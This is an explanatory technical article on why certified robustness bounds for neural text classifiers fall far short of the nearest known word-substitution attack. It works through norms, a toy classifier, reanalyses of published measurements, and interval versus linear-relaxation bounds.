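# Why certified robustness bounds for text classifiers fall short of the nearest known attack

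## What do a certificate and an attack each measure?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or world, sport, business or science for a news story. Neural networks do this well on ordinary text, but a change that preserves the meaning can flip the label. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) describe a review whose writer had "finally found a movie worse than" another one. Their model labelled the review negative, but switched to positive after "discovered" replaced "found".

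An attack searches for an altered text that the model labels differently from the original. A certificate is a proof that the model gives the same label to every input in a stated region around the original. A certified region can never contain a text that changes the label, but it can end well short of the nearest one. In practice it often extends only a small fraction of the distance at which an attack succeeds, and nobody knows which texts in between are safe. The proofs may be loose, or the attacks may miss closer texts that change the label. The certified regions may also consist almost entirely of points that correspond to no words.

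### Texts as points in a space

A neural text classifier first applies an embedding, which maps each word in a finite vocabulary to its own vector of d real numbers. A text of m words becomes m vectors laid end to end, or m × d numbers. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses between 5 and 100 numbers per word. At 50 numbers per word, a 25-word sentence is a single point in 1,250-dimensional space. The network returns a score for each label at any point in that space, even if the point doesn't correspond to a text. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label, and the prediction changes when the margin falls below zero.

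Much of the work on certificates for text concerns word substitution. The attacker may replace any word with one from that word's substitution set, but may not add, delete or reorder words. Jia and colleagues built these sets from each word's eight nearest neighbours in a separate embedding that had been adjusted to push antonyms apart, then used a language model to discard swaps that made the text much less probable. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) still starts from nearest neighbours in an embedding.

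The options in such lists multiply across words, so ten words with five options each give 5¹⁰ texts, nearly ten million. For the film reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the median number of permitted texts per review was 10³¹ and the maximum was 10²⁷¹. Enumeration, which means running the model on every permitted text, would give an exact answer but is infeasible at this size.

The distance between two texts can be measured in several ways, three of which are vector norms. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate. A shift of 3 in one coordinate and 4 in another has length 7 in ℓ1, 5 in ℓ2 and 4 in ℓ∞. All points within a given distance of the input form a ball around it.

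Two other measures don't depend on the embedding. One is the number of changed words, so swapping "good" for "great" counts the same as swapping it for "terrible". The other, edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Terminology is inconsistent across papers. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) uses "safe radius" for a number of changed words, while La Malfa and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for a length in embedding space.

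### A bound from inside and a bound from outside

For a given input and norm, the boundary distance is the distance from the input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. La Malfa and colleagues call it the maximal safe radius. A verifier would ideally return this number, but Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a simple network. This means that the computing time of every known exact method can become impractically long as the network grows. Researchers therefore compute lower and upper bounds on the distance instead.

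A certificate gives a radius around an input within which the classifier's prediction provably cannot change. Shi and colleagues consider the smallest margin over all points within ε of the input. They cannot compute this minimum, so they compute a provable lower bound on it. If the bound is positive, the true minimum is too, and the prediction is the same at every point within ε. The bound decreases as ε grows, and the certified radius is the largest ε for which it stays positive.

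A ball can fail the test because the margin really goes negative somewhere in it or because the bound has become too pessimistic, and the failure alone doesn't show which. The method of Jia and colleagues, for example, computes a set of values that contains every loss the permitted texts can cause, and usually other values as well, so a bad value in the set need not come from any permitted text. A model can therefore be safe on an input that no available method can certify.

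When an attack finds an altered text that gets a different label, that text alone proves that the decision boundary is no further away. The boundary may be much nearer, which is why Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, describe an adversarial example as only a loose upper bound. La Malfa and colleagues illustrate the gap between the certified radius and the nearest successful attack with a review containing the word "strange". Replacing it with "odd" stays inside the certified radius, so the change is safe. Replacing it with "timeless" falls in the gap, where neither method shows whether the change is safe.

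A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) explain that a search that inspects K candidate paraphrases without finding a change of label shows only that those K candidates don't change it. Jia and colleagues attacked their models with a genetic algorithm, which creates new candidates from the most promising earlier ones. It kept 60 candidates and ran for 40 rounds per text, so it tried thousands of candidates out of a median of 10³¹.

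An attack's failure on many inputs doesn't show that a classifier is robust either. If an attack fails on all of 1,000 independently drawn inputs, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's formula gives 95 per cent confidence that the same attack would succeed on at most 0.3 per cent of new inputs. A better attack might still succeed on most of those inputs.

If the permitted texts are few enough to try them all, however, a failed search is an exact certificate. When there are too many to try, a dense enough search can still establish some robustness. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show, within a linear approximation around the text, that if nearly every point within a budget η has a candidate within δ of it, a failed search establishes robustness out to η − 2δ. But the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of directions in which the text can vary.

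### Four distances in order

One more distance completes the picture. The nearest-text distance is the distance from the input to the closest real text, among the permitted changes, that the model labels differently. It differs from the boundary distance because the boundary usually runs through empty space, where no text lies. The attack distance is the distance to whichever adversarial text a particular attack found. The four stand in a fixed order:

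certified radius ≤ boundary distance ≤ nearest-text distance ≤ attack distance

A sound certified radius can't exceed the distance to any adversarial text an attack finds. The proof can't cover a point where the prediction changes, so the radius stops at or before the decision boundary. The prediction has already changed at any adversarial text, so the boundary is at least as close as the nearest one. An attack may not find the nearest one, so the text it returns is at that distance or farther.

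It is easy to confuse the distance to the decision boundary with the distance to the nearest perturbed text of a different class. La Malfa and colleagues equate the two in their introduction, although they later note that the ball around an input also contains points with no meaning as text. Equating them does little harm for images, since almost any point close to an image is another image, but for text it hides one possible explanation for the gap between the certified bound and the nearest known attack.

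Dividing neighbours in the chain splits the gap into factors:

certified radius / attack distance = (certified radius / boundary distance) × (boundary distance / nearest-text distance) × (nearest-text distance / attack distance)

The three factors are the looseness ratio, the discreteness ratio and the search ratio. Each lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 means its cause contributes nothing. A better verifier raises the looseness ratio, and a better attack raises the search ratio. The discreteness ratio depends on the model and its vocabulary, so it would remain even with a perfect verifier and a perfect attack.

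### A classifier small enough to work by hand

Let the embedding have one dimension and let the input be a single word at x = 0. The margin is

m(x) = 2 + relu(x + 1) − 2·relu(x)

where relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the commonest nonlinear operation in neural networks. The vocabulary holds five other words, at −4, −2, 1.5, 5 and 7.

| Position of the word | −4 | −2 | 0 (input) | 1.5 | 5 | 7 |
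|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | −2 | −4 |

To the left of the input the margin sinks from 3 to 2 and stays there. To the right it falls as 3 − x and crosses zero at x = 3, so the boundary distance is 3. No word sits at 3. The nearest word with a negative margin is at 5, which makes the nearest-text distance 5. An attack that picks the word with the largest drop in margin passes over 5 and returns 7. Interval arithmetic, a cheap method that bounds each term of the formula separately, certifies a radius of only 1. The whole gap is then

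1/7 = 1/3 × 3/5 × 5/7

A reader who saw only the two numbers that papers usually report, 1 and 7, would learn that the certificate covers a seventh of the distance, and nothing about why. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add instead of multiplying, loose bounds account for 56 per cent of this gap, discrete words for 26 per cent and the attack's choice of word for 17 per cent. (The example is invented, so these shares carry no information about real classifiers.)

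The certified ball, from −1 to 1, contains no word except the input. The largest truly safe ball, from −3 to 3, also contains the words at −2 and 1.5. The word at −4 is harmless too, and closer than any harmful word, but a ball of radius 4 would include the stretch between 3 and 4, where the prediction has already changed. No ball-shaped certificate can therefore cover that word, however exact the method. An attack can also fail even though a harmful word exists. A search limited to the two nearest words, at 1.5 and −2, would miss the harmful word at 5.

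The product holds for each input separately. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios preserves it, but averaging the ratios themselves generally does not, so splitting the gap over a whole test set has to start from individual inputs.

If no permitted text changes the prediction, the nearest-text distance is infinite and the attack has nothing to return. Papers then report a placeholder value by convention. Wu and colleagues, for instance, use a value just above the largest distance they consider. This value shows where the search ended and is not an attack distance.

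### When the comparison breaks

The order of the four distances is guaranteed only if they are all defined for the same model, norm, text positions and permitted words. Published comparisons do not always meet these conditions.

The easiest thing to check is whether the certificate and the attack use the same norm. Shi and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest label-changing word for a small classifier of online reviews. It averaged 13.9 in ℓ1, 1.0 in ℓ2 and 0.155 in ℓ∞. Their certified radius in ℓ∞ averaged 0.043. The ℓ∞ distance is less than 4 times this radius, but comparing the radius with the ℓ1 distance would suggest a gap of more than 300 to 1.

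An ℓ2 certificate can be converted to an ℓ∞ certificate, but the certified radius shrinks. The largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius r in d dimensions has radius r/√d, so in 50 dimensions the radius shrinks about sevenfold. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a network intrusion detector in ℓ2 but sets attack budgets in ℓ∞, and it lists this mismatch as its most important limitation.

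The number of positions that may change also matters, in a subtler way. Suppose a two-word text has margin 3 − x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the shifts of the two words. If only one word may move, it has to move by 3 to reach the boundary. If both may move, 1.5 each is enough. A certificate of radius 2.5 for single-word changes and a successful two-word attack at 1.5 per word are therefore both correct, and comparing them would be meaningless.

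Even with the positions fixed, distance can be measured in two ways. Shi and colleagues let each perturbed word move by up to ε independently, while La Malfa and colleagues measure the length of the joined perturbation vector. In this example, the boundary lies at 1.5 by the per-word measure and at about 2.12 by the joined ℓ2 measure.

Differences in which words are permitted cause the most trouble, because attacks and certificates tend to come from different papers. The genetic attack that Jia and colleagues borrowed recalculated its allowed substitutions after every change, so the texts it could reach did not correspond to any fixed region. One swap could allow or rule out others, and several replacements in a row could move a word away from its original meaning. Jia and colleagues made every substitution list depend only on the original text, so that the attack and the certificate covered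 the same set. Bouri and colleagues also object that many certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonym lists, which a real defender often lacks.

If an attack and a certificate use different word lists, the consequences depend on the kind of certificate. A certificate for a ball in embedding space covers every point in the ball, so the attack still cannot succeed inside it. Only the last link of the chain can fail, because the attack may find an adversarial text closer than the nearest one on the official list. A certificate built from substitution sets covers only the listed substitutions, so a single word from outside the lists may defeat it.

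*AdaptDel* (2025) tests its models against attacks that only substitute words, such as TextFooler, and against attacks that insert and delete words, such as Clare. An inserted word shifts every later word by one place, which makes position-by-position distance in embedding space a poor measure of how much the text changed. A certificate for all changes within a given edit distance also covers substitution attacks that change no more words than that, but a certificate for substitutions alone does not cover insertions or deletions.

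A certified bound and an attack distance must concern the same model to be comparable, which is easy to overlook with a popular family of certificates, those for smoothed classifiers. A smoothed classifier returns the majority vote of a base model over many randomly altered copies of the input; *CluCERT* (2025) uses 1,000 copies made by word substitution. The certificate applies to the vote, so its bound can't be directly compared with the distance of an attack on the base model.

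### Counting inputs instead of measuring distances

The gap can also be measured without distances, using a set of changes fixed in advance, such as every combination of words from the substitution sets. Robust accuracy, as Jia and colleagues call it, is the share of test inputs for which the model stays correct under all of these changes. They cannot compute it, for the same reason as before, so they bound it from both sides. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and the method certifies, is a lower bound. Accuracy under attack, the share still classified correctly after a given attack has tried to change the prediction, is an upper bound.

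Certified accuracy can be computed from certified radii. *CluCERT*, for example, computes a certified radius for each input, then reports certified accuracy at a given number of changed words as the share of inputs whose radius is at least that large. Each set of permitted changes therefore gives one measurement, in percentage points, of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

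In the toy example, suppose the permitted replacements are the words at −2 and 1.5. Both are harmless, so no attack can succeed and the input counts towards accuracy under attack. Interval arithmetic, applied to everything from −2 to 1.5, puts the lowest possible margin at −1 when it is really 1.5. The method therefore issues no certificate, and the input does not count towards certified accuracy. Many such cases in a test set can leave robust accuracy almost unknown. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) trained small review classifiers in the ordinary way and allowed each word up to eight near-synonyms. They could not certify any input, while roughly half of the inputs were still classified correctly under their attacks, so the robust accuracy of these models lies somewhere between 0 and about 50 per cent.

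Counting inputs gives less information than measuring distances, because an input whose certificate narrowly fails counts the same as one whose bound is off by a factor of a million. The size of the gap also depends on the chosen set of changes. If the set is small enough, the gap disappears, because any method can certify a region that contains little more than the input.

The two percentages must also share a denominator. Certified accuracy usually refers to all test inputs. *AdaptDel* computes accuracy under attack only over inputs that the model originally classified correctly, and it counts an attack that exceeds the 7,200-second limit as a failed attack. Suppose a model is right on 80 per cent of inputs, a method certifies 60 per cent of all inputs, and the model still classifies 75 per cent of the originally correct inputs correctly under attack. Accuracy under attack is then 75 per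 cent of 80 per cent, or 60 per cent of all inputs, which equals the certified accuracy even though the reported figures differ by 15 points.

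## How large is the measured gap, and how much of it comes from the reporting?

Two papers from 2020 each give both a certified radius and the distance to a label-changing word for the same text classifiers. Shi and colleagues found distances between 1.4 and 53 times the radius. In the averages of La Malfa and colleagues, the distance is up to several hundred times the radius, but a factor of 12 to 20 comes from how they recorded searches that found nothing. Both studies used networks that were small even in 2020, so their figures don't describe current classifiers.

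### Trying every word at one position

Shi and colleagues trained Transformers with one, two or three layers to label short texts as positive or negative. (A Transformer updates each word's vector at every layer, using the vectors of the other words.) The texts were business reviews from Yelp and sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The averages cover only 10 correctly classified test examples of at most 32 words.

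The attacker may change one word. For each position in a sentence, Shi and colleagues computed the certified radius, which is how far the word's vector can provably move in any direction without changing the label. They then tried every word in the vocabulary there and recorded the distance to the closest one that changed the label. Each cell below gives the average certified radius, the average distance to that closest word, and the first as a percentage of the second, with averages taken over positions and examples.

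| Dataset | Layers | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 1.809 / 13.917 (13%) | 0.483 / 1.005 (48%) | 0.043 / 0.155 (27%) |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.512 / 15.452 (3%) | 0.149 / 1.103 (14%) | 0.013 / 0.161 (8%) |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.284 / 15.041 (2%) | 0.072 / 1.090 (7%) | 0.006 / 0.187 (3%) |
| SST | 1 | 2.689 / 8.849 (30%) | 0.454 / 0.658 (69%) | 0.036 / 0.111 (32%) |
| SST | 2 | 1.969 / 8.367 (24%) | 0.315 / 0.628 (50%) | 0.024 / 0.105 (23%) |
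| SST | 3 | 1.031 / 7.877 (13%) | 0.173 / 0.590 (29%) | 0.014 / 0.101 (13%) |

None of this gap comes from missed attacks, because the search covered the whole vocabulary and therefore found the nearest-text distance itself, giving a search ratio of exactly 1. The gap comes from some mixture of loose bounds and empty space between words. From one layer to three, the certified radius on Yelp in ℓ2 shrinks almost sevenfold, while the distance to the nearest label-changing word barely changes with depth, so the widening gap probably comes from looser bounds. The gap also depends on the norm, because the same words lie at very different relative distances in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

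An attacker restricted to synonyms would have fewer words to choose from, so the nearest successful attack might be farther away than the table shows. The gap between the certified bound and a realistic attack could therefore be larger than the one measured here.

The comparison stops at one word because an exhaustive search over two words takes too many runs of the model. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, searching one position takes 10,000 runs, and searching a pair of positions takes 100 million. Shi and colleagues did compute certified radii for two-word changes, averaging 0.035 in ℓ2 for the three-layer Yelp model, but they had no upper bound to compare them with.

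They considered their gaps reasonable because earlier work on feed-forward networks, a simpler design without connections between word positions, had found upper bounds roughly ten times the lower bounds. That ratio holds for 13 of the 18 averages in the table, including every one for SST, but not for the three-layer Yelp model, where the upper bound is 15 times the lower bound in ℓ2, about 31 times in ℓ∞ and 53 times in ℓ1.

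### The same study with a standard Transformer

The percentages in the table are for a modified Transformer. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean from each vector and divides by the standard deviation, but Shi and colleagues removed the division because it loosened their bounds. This barely reduced accuracy, with the one-layer Yelp model scoring 91.5 per cent, compared with 91.7 per cent for the standard version.

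In the standard network, which keeps the division, the one-layer Yelp certificate in ℓ2 extends to 0.019, and the nearest label-changing word is 15.384 away. The certificate therefore covers about 0.13 per cent of the distance, compared with 48 per cent in the altered network. With two layers, it covers about 0.016 per cent. The nearest label-changing word is also about 15 times farther away in the standard network than in the altered one, so only the ratios are comparable between the two.

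Shi and colleagues disclose all this in an appendix, and it is legitimate to alter a network to make it easier to verify. But a reader who takes 48 per cent as the figure for one-layer Transformers in general will be wrong by a factor of several hundred. Shi and colleagues also left out large pre-trained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly with the methods of the time.

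The choice of certificate matters even more than the choice of network. Shi and colleagues also used interval arithmetic on their altered networks, certifying an average radius of 0.00031 for the one-layer Yelp model and 0.00000000071 for the three-layer model. The ℓ2 gap for the three-layer model is about 1.5 billion to 1. Each of these numbers describes one certificate applied to one network, not Transformers in general.

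Shi and colleagues do not state what distance they recorded at positions where no word in the vocabulary changes the label, if any exist. A large stand-in value would inflate the average distance. They also report the minimum over positions, which a large stand-in can't affect as long as at least one position in the example has a label-changing word. Percentages computed from the minima differ from those in the table by at most 9 points. For the one-layer Yelp model in ℓ2, for example, the minima are 0.384 and 0.695, which gives 55 per cent. The treatment of such positions therefore probably has little effect on the gap in this study.

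### When a failed search counts as a distance

La Malfa and colleagues appear to show a far wider gap. They trained two older kinds of network. Convolutional networks slide small filters along the text, and LSTMs read the words in order and keep a memory of earlier ones. They left both untuned to measure the robustness of ordinary baselines. The texts were film reviews from IMDB and SST and news items from AG News and NEWS. The researchers cut each text to a maximum length, from 14 words for NEWS to 100 for IMDB, and averaged the results over 100 texts per dataset.

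The certified radii came from two existing tools, CNN-Cert for the convolutional networks and POPQORN for the LSTMs. Both bound each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions and carry those bounds through the network. La Malfa and colleagues found the attack distances with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on substitutions that have already lowered the network's confidence. Candidate replacements came from the 1,000 or 10,000 words nearest to the original, and a filter removed those with an unsuitable part of speech.

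The reported distances are fractions of the embedding's diameter, the longest distance possible in that space after every coordinate is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With 50 numbers per word, the ℓ2 diameter is √50, about 7.07. For SST with GloVe, a widely used set of pre-trained word vectors, the average certified radius is 0.007 of the diameter and the average upper bound is 0.646, about 92 times as large.

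However, the search found a label-changing substitution for only 37.4 per cent of the words. For the other 62.6 per cent, La Malfa and colleagues entered the full diameter as the upper bound. They state this openly in the caption of their table. The average therefore combines real distances with a large number of ones, and a short calculation can separate them. If s is the average distance for the words where the search succeeded, then

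0.646 = 0.626 × 1 + 0.374 × s

which gives s ≈ 0.05. Divided by the certified radius of 0.007, this is a gap of about 8 to 1 instead of 92 to 1.

An appendix to their paper confirms the result. It reports an average distance of 0.385 for successful words only, not divided by the diameter. Dividing by the diameter of 7.07 gives 0.054.

The printed upper bounds contain very little information about distance. For every classifier in the table, the upper bound is within about 0.02 of the share of words for which the search failed. A more robust model or a weaker search raises that share, even if every successful substitution stays at the same distance.

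The diameter is also a poor substitute for a missing attack distance. A search may fail because no replacement word changes the label, or because the nearest one that does is outside the search range, fails the grammar filter, or is missed by the search. The diameter is not the distance to an adversarial text in any of these cases. For some IMDB texts, using embeddings of 10 numbers per word, La Malfa and colleagues certified a radius larger than the diameter, so no replacement of the tested word can change the label. Recording the diameter as the attack distance for these texts would put it below the certified radius, which is impossible for a real attack.

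### Recalculating the other rows

The same correction works for the other classifiers. The table below uses the less rounded distances from the appendix of La Malfa and colleagues where they exist. All distances are in ℓ2, and each word is represented by 50 numbers. The last two columns are recalculations that do not appear in the paper. Keras stands for an embedding the network learned along with its task, and GloVeTwitter for vectors pre-trained on tweets.

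| Dataset and embedding | Words with a successful substitution | Certified radius | Distance when successful | Gap with failures at the diameter | Gap without failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Keras | 1.4% | 0.394 | 0.410 | 18 | 1.0 |
| IMDB, GloVe | 5.1% | 0.133 | 0.390 | 51 | 2.9 |
| IMDB, GloVeTwitter | 7.7% | 0.143 | 0.329 | 46 | 2.3 |
| AG News, Keras | 15.6% | ≈ 0.014 | 0.396 | ≈ 430 | ≈ 28 |
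| AG News, GloVe | 10.8% | ≈ 0.035 | 0.438 | ≈ 180 | ≈ 12 |
| AG News, GloVeTwitter | 6.6% | ≈ 0.05 | 0.336 | ≈ 130 | ≈ 7 |
| SST, Keras | 19.9% | 0.029 | 0.444 | 200 | 15 |
| SST, GloVe | 37.4% | 0.053 | 0.385 | 86 | 7.3 |
| SST, GloVeTwitter | 36.3% | 0.059 | 0.329 | 78 | 5.6 |
| NEWS, GloVe | 34.0% | 0.013 | 0.405 | 370 | 31 |
| NEWS, GloVeTwitter | 30.6% | 0.009 | 0.314 | 560 | 35 |

Removing the failures shrinks the gap by a factor of 12 to 20 in every row. On a logarithmic scale, the share of the apparent gap due to the treatment of failures ranges from 42 per cent for NEWS with GloVe to nearly all for IMDB with Keras. It is 56 per cent for SST with GloVe.

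(The table omits two NEWS classifiers with 100 numbers per word. Their printed averages fit the other figures only if the authors divided by 7.07 instead of the correct diameter of 10. Their unscaled distances give gaps of about 25 and 52.)

These corrected ratios also have problems, of which rounding is the smallest. For IMDB with Keras, applying the formula to the main table gives s = 0, because there are so few successes that rounding errors dominate the result. The appendix avoids this. For AG News, the paper gives the ℓ2 radii only as fractions of the diameter, to one significant digit, so the 28 for Keras could plausibly be anything from 22 to 37.

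A more serious problem is that the two averages now cover different words. The certified radius is an average over all words, while the attack distance is an average over only the vulnerable ones. In the IMDB result with Keras, the attack succeeded on only 1.4 per cent of the words, so the gap of 1.0 does not establish that the certificate is perfect. Suppose 98 out of 100 words have a certified radius of 0.40 and the two vulnerable ones have a radius of 0.10. The average radius is 0.394, as in the table, yet the attack distance for the vulnerable words is about four times their own radius.

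The corrected ratios probably understate the gap for vulnerable words in every case, because a vulnerable word's certified radius can't exceed the distance at which the attack succeeded, while a robust word's radius has no such limit. Robust words have no attack distance, so they have no measured gap.

The search limits also affect the distances. GloVe has about 400,000 words, so even 10,000 neighbours are only 2.5 per cent of the vocabulary, and successful substitutions are close to the original partly because the search excluded more distant words. The distances for GloVeTwitter are nearly the same on all four datasets, between 0.314 and 0.336, which may reflect the spacing of words in that embedding, or the search range, more than the classifiers. The grammar filter may have had the opposite effect, increasing the distances by removing a closer word that changes the label.

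### What a usable comparison would record

The most useful addition to both studies would be a list of the certified radius and attack distance for each position in each text. Ratios of averages can hide large differences between words. Suppose the nearest label-changing replacements for two words both lie at distance 1, and the certified radii are 0.9 and 0.01. On average, the certificate covers a little under half of the distance, but for the second word the attack distance is 100 times the certified radius. The minima that Shi and colleagues report have a related weakness, because the smallest certified radius and the smallest attack distance in a sentence may belong to different words.

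Failed searches need a separate count instead of a place in the average, with a note on whether the search was exhaustive.

The certificate and the attack also need the same constraints. La Malfa and colleagues certified every direction in embedding space but searched only among nearby, grammatical replacements. Such a filter makes an attack more realistic, but part of the gap then comes from the filter. Running the search with and without the filter would show how much. Shi and colleagues come closer to matching the constraints, since their search covers every word that could fall inside the ball, but they report only averages.

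### Measurements since 2020

More recent work offers few direct comparisons of distances in embedding space. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares a certified radius with the distances between related words rather than the distance to an attack. The model is a toy classifier with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, and it updates an internal state as it reads each word. Its certified radius in ℓ∞ is 0.0001, well below the average distance between a word and the same word with one character missing. A radius of 0.001 would only just reach the closest synonym pairs. These comparisons help readers interpret the size of the radius, but they don't measure the gap, because a nearby typo or synonym doesn't necessarily change the label.

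Measuring robustness in changed words can remove the gap entirely when few words change. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* allowed about five substitutes per word and ran the classifier on every combination of up to three or four changes, for 200 texts per dataset. Each text therefore either had an adversarial version or received an exact certificate. On short film-review sentences, BERT withstood every one-word change in 80 per cent of cases and every four-word change in 32.5 per cent. BERT is far larger than any model that Shi and colleagues could verify. But the running time grows quickly with the length of the text and the number of changes. For IMDB reviews, certifying BERT against three changes took almost two hours per text on average, and the paper gives no results for four.

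The clearest recent comparison, which counts inputs, comes from *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025), where an attacker can insert, delete or replace single characters. For one edit, the paper tested the same small convolutional classifiers with an attack called Charmer, two certification methods and a brute-force check. The check ran the model on as many as 85,686 altered versions of a single AG News text. Because it is exact, it shows whether the gap lies between the certified bound and the true value or between the true value and the attack's result.

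The paper's most accurate AG News models classified 74.80 per cent of the unaltered texts correctly. Accuracy under attack was 62.20 per cent, and the exact robust accuracy was 62.07 per cent. The two certification methods proved robustness for 29.10 and 38.80 per cent of the texts. Accuracy under attack was therefore 23.4 points above the better certified result. Missed attacks account for 0.13 points of that gap, and failed proofs account for the rest. With one edit, the attack overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.17 points on any dataset tested.

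The gap between the attack and the better certificate still varied widely between datasets. For models trained with the same settings, it was 33 points on SST, 9 on IMDB and about 1 on a set of fake-news articles, though the last figure is based on only 50 articles. As with the altered Transformers, these figures come from models that the researchers had adapted to make certification possible. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained similar SST models without that constraint, accuracy rose from 63–67 per cent to 86–89 per cent, but their own method certified none of the inputs.

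With two edits, there were too many possible texts to check by brute force. The same AG News models had an accuracy under attack of 46.47 per cent, and the only method that could still issue certificates covered 13.93 per cent. Without an exact value, nobody knows how much of the 32.5-point difference comes from missed attacks and how much from failed proofs.

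## How much do loose bounds contribute?

Researchers can rarely measure the slack in a certified bound exactly, because they rarely know the distance to the decision boundary. A better certificate for the same input gives a minimum for the slack. If one method certifies a radius of 0.1 and another certifies 0.4, the boundary is at least 0.4 away, so the smaller radius covers at most a quarter of the safe distance. Most of the evidence on loose bounds comes from comparisons like this, and the actual slack may be larger because the better certificate may also be loose.

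### From intervals to lines

Interval bound propagation is interval arithmetic for a whole network. It computes a lowest and a highest value for every number in the network, layer by layer, using only the ranges from the step before. The toy classifier's margin was

m(x) = 2 + relu(x + 1) − 2·relu(x)

If x varies between −ε and ε, with ε no larger than 1, then relu(x + 1) lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and −2·relu(x) lies between −2ε and 0. Adding the lowest values to the constant 2 gives a lower bound of 2 + (1 − ε) − 2ε, or 3 − 3ε. This bound reaches zero at ε = 1, so the certified radius is 1.

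This radius is smaller than the boundary distance of 3 because interval arithmetic minimizes each term separately. The term relu(x + 1) is smallest at x = −ε and −2·relu(x) is smallest at x = ε, so the bound combines two minima that no single x gives.

Linear relaxation keeps the shared dependence on x by bounding each relu with a straight line. Since relu(z) is never less than z, relu(x + 1) is at least x + 1. For relu(x), the line from (−ε, 0) to (ε, ε) has height (x + ε)/2 and never drops below the function on this range. Together these give

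m(x) ≥ 2 + (x + 1) − (x + ε) = 3 − ε

The x terms cancel. The bound stays positive until ε = 3, so linear relaxation recovers the whole boundary distance.

This works only with a good choice of line. For any slope α between 0 and 1, relu(z) is also at least αz. Once ε exceeds 1, so that x + 1 can be negative, a slope of α gives a certified radius of (2 + α)/(2 − α), which is 3 for α = 1, about 1.67 for α = 0.5, and 1 for α = 0. The last is no better than intervals. A common rule is to use slope 1 if the range of z extends farther above zero than below it, and slope 0 otherwise, because this leaves the smaller area between the line and the relu. Here the rule gives the better slope. A later method, α-CROWN, instead tunes all the slopes in a network by gradient ascent to raise the final bound.

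The relaxed margin is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates plus a constant. Its minimum over a ball of radius ε is its value at the centre minus ε times a norm of the weights. That norm is the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 ball, the ℓ2 length for an ℓ2 ball and the sum of absolute weights for an ℓ∞ ball. Interval arithmetic has to start from the smallest box around the ball, which is the same for all three norms. This would explain why Shi and colleagues report identical interval radii for all three. In 256 dimensions, the size of the vectors in their attention layers, the corners of that box are 16 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ℓ2 ball.

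On a real Transformer, the three-layer Yelp model, linear relaxation certifies an ℓ2 radius about 100 million times the radius from intervals. Both methods certify the same network, so looseness accounts for a factor of at least 100 million in the interval method's gap of 1.5 billion to 1. Each added layer divides the interval radius by roughly 300 to 1,400 and the linear relaxation radius by 1.4 to 3.2.

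The order of the calculation also affects how tight the bounds are. A forward pass expresses each layer's bounds in terms of the input as it goes. A backward pass starts from the quantity to be bounded and substitutes earlier layers one at a time, which is slower but tighter. On a smaller Yelp model, Shi and colleagues certified an average ℓ2 radius of 0.599 with forward passes alone and 0.947 with backward passes alone. Combining the two gave 0.946 in 26 seconds, compared with 140 seconds for backward passes alone. For this model, the forward method's radius was therefore at least 37 per cent too small because of the calculation alone.

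### Products of two uncertain numbers

Straight-line bounds work well when uncertain terms are added together. Attention, the operation that lets a Transformer combine information from different words, also multiplies them. The network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each word. The score between two words is the dot product of one word's query and the other's key, found by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Softmax turns a word's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values.

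Suppose that a query coordinate x lies between l₁ and u₁, a range of width a, and a key coordinate y lies between l₂ and u₂, a range of width b. Over this box the graph of xy is saddle-shaped. A linear relaxation needs one plane above the saddle and one below. For the upper plane, Shi and colleagues use

u₂·x + l₁·y − l₁·u₂

Subtracting xy leaves an error of (x − l₁)(u₂ − y). It is zero along two edges of the box and grows to ab at the corner where x is highest and y is lowest.

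*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) adds a second upper plane that touches the saddle along the other two edges. Its error is (u₁ − x)(y − l₂), which reaches ab at the opposite corner. Each plane is exact where the other is at its worst, and the better of the two is off by at most ab/4 at any point. If s and t are the positions of x and y within their ranges, as fractions from 0 to 1, the two errors are ab·s(1 − t) and ab·(1 − s)t. Their product is at most (ab/4)², so they can't both exceed ab/4.

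If both ranges run from −1 to 1, the plane of Shi and colleagues has height 3 at x = 1, y = −1, where the product is −1. The error is 4, and the other plane is exact there. In the centre of the box, where the product is 0, both planes have height 1. (Plain intervals would cap the product at 1 everywhere, so the plane alone is a worse bound at that corner. It pays off only if x and y depend on the same inputs and their terms can cancel later.)

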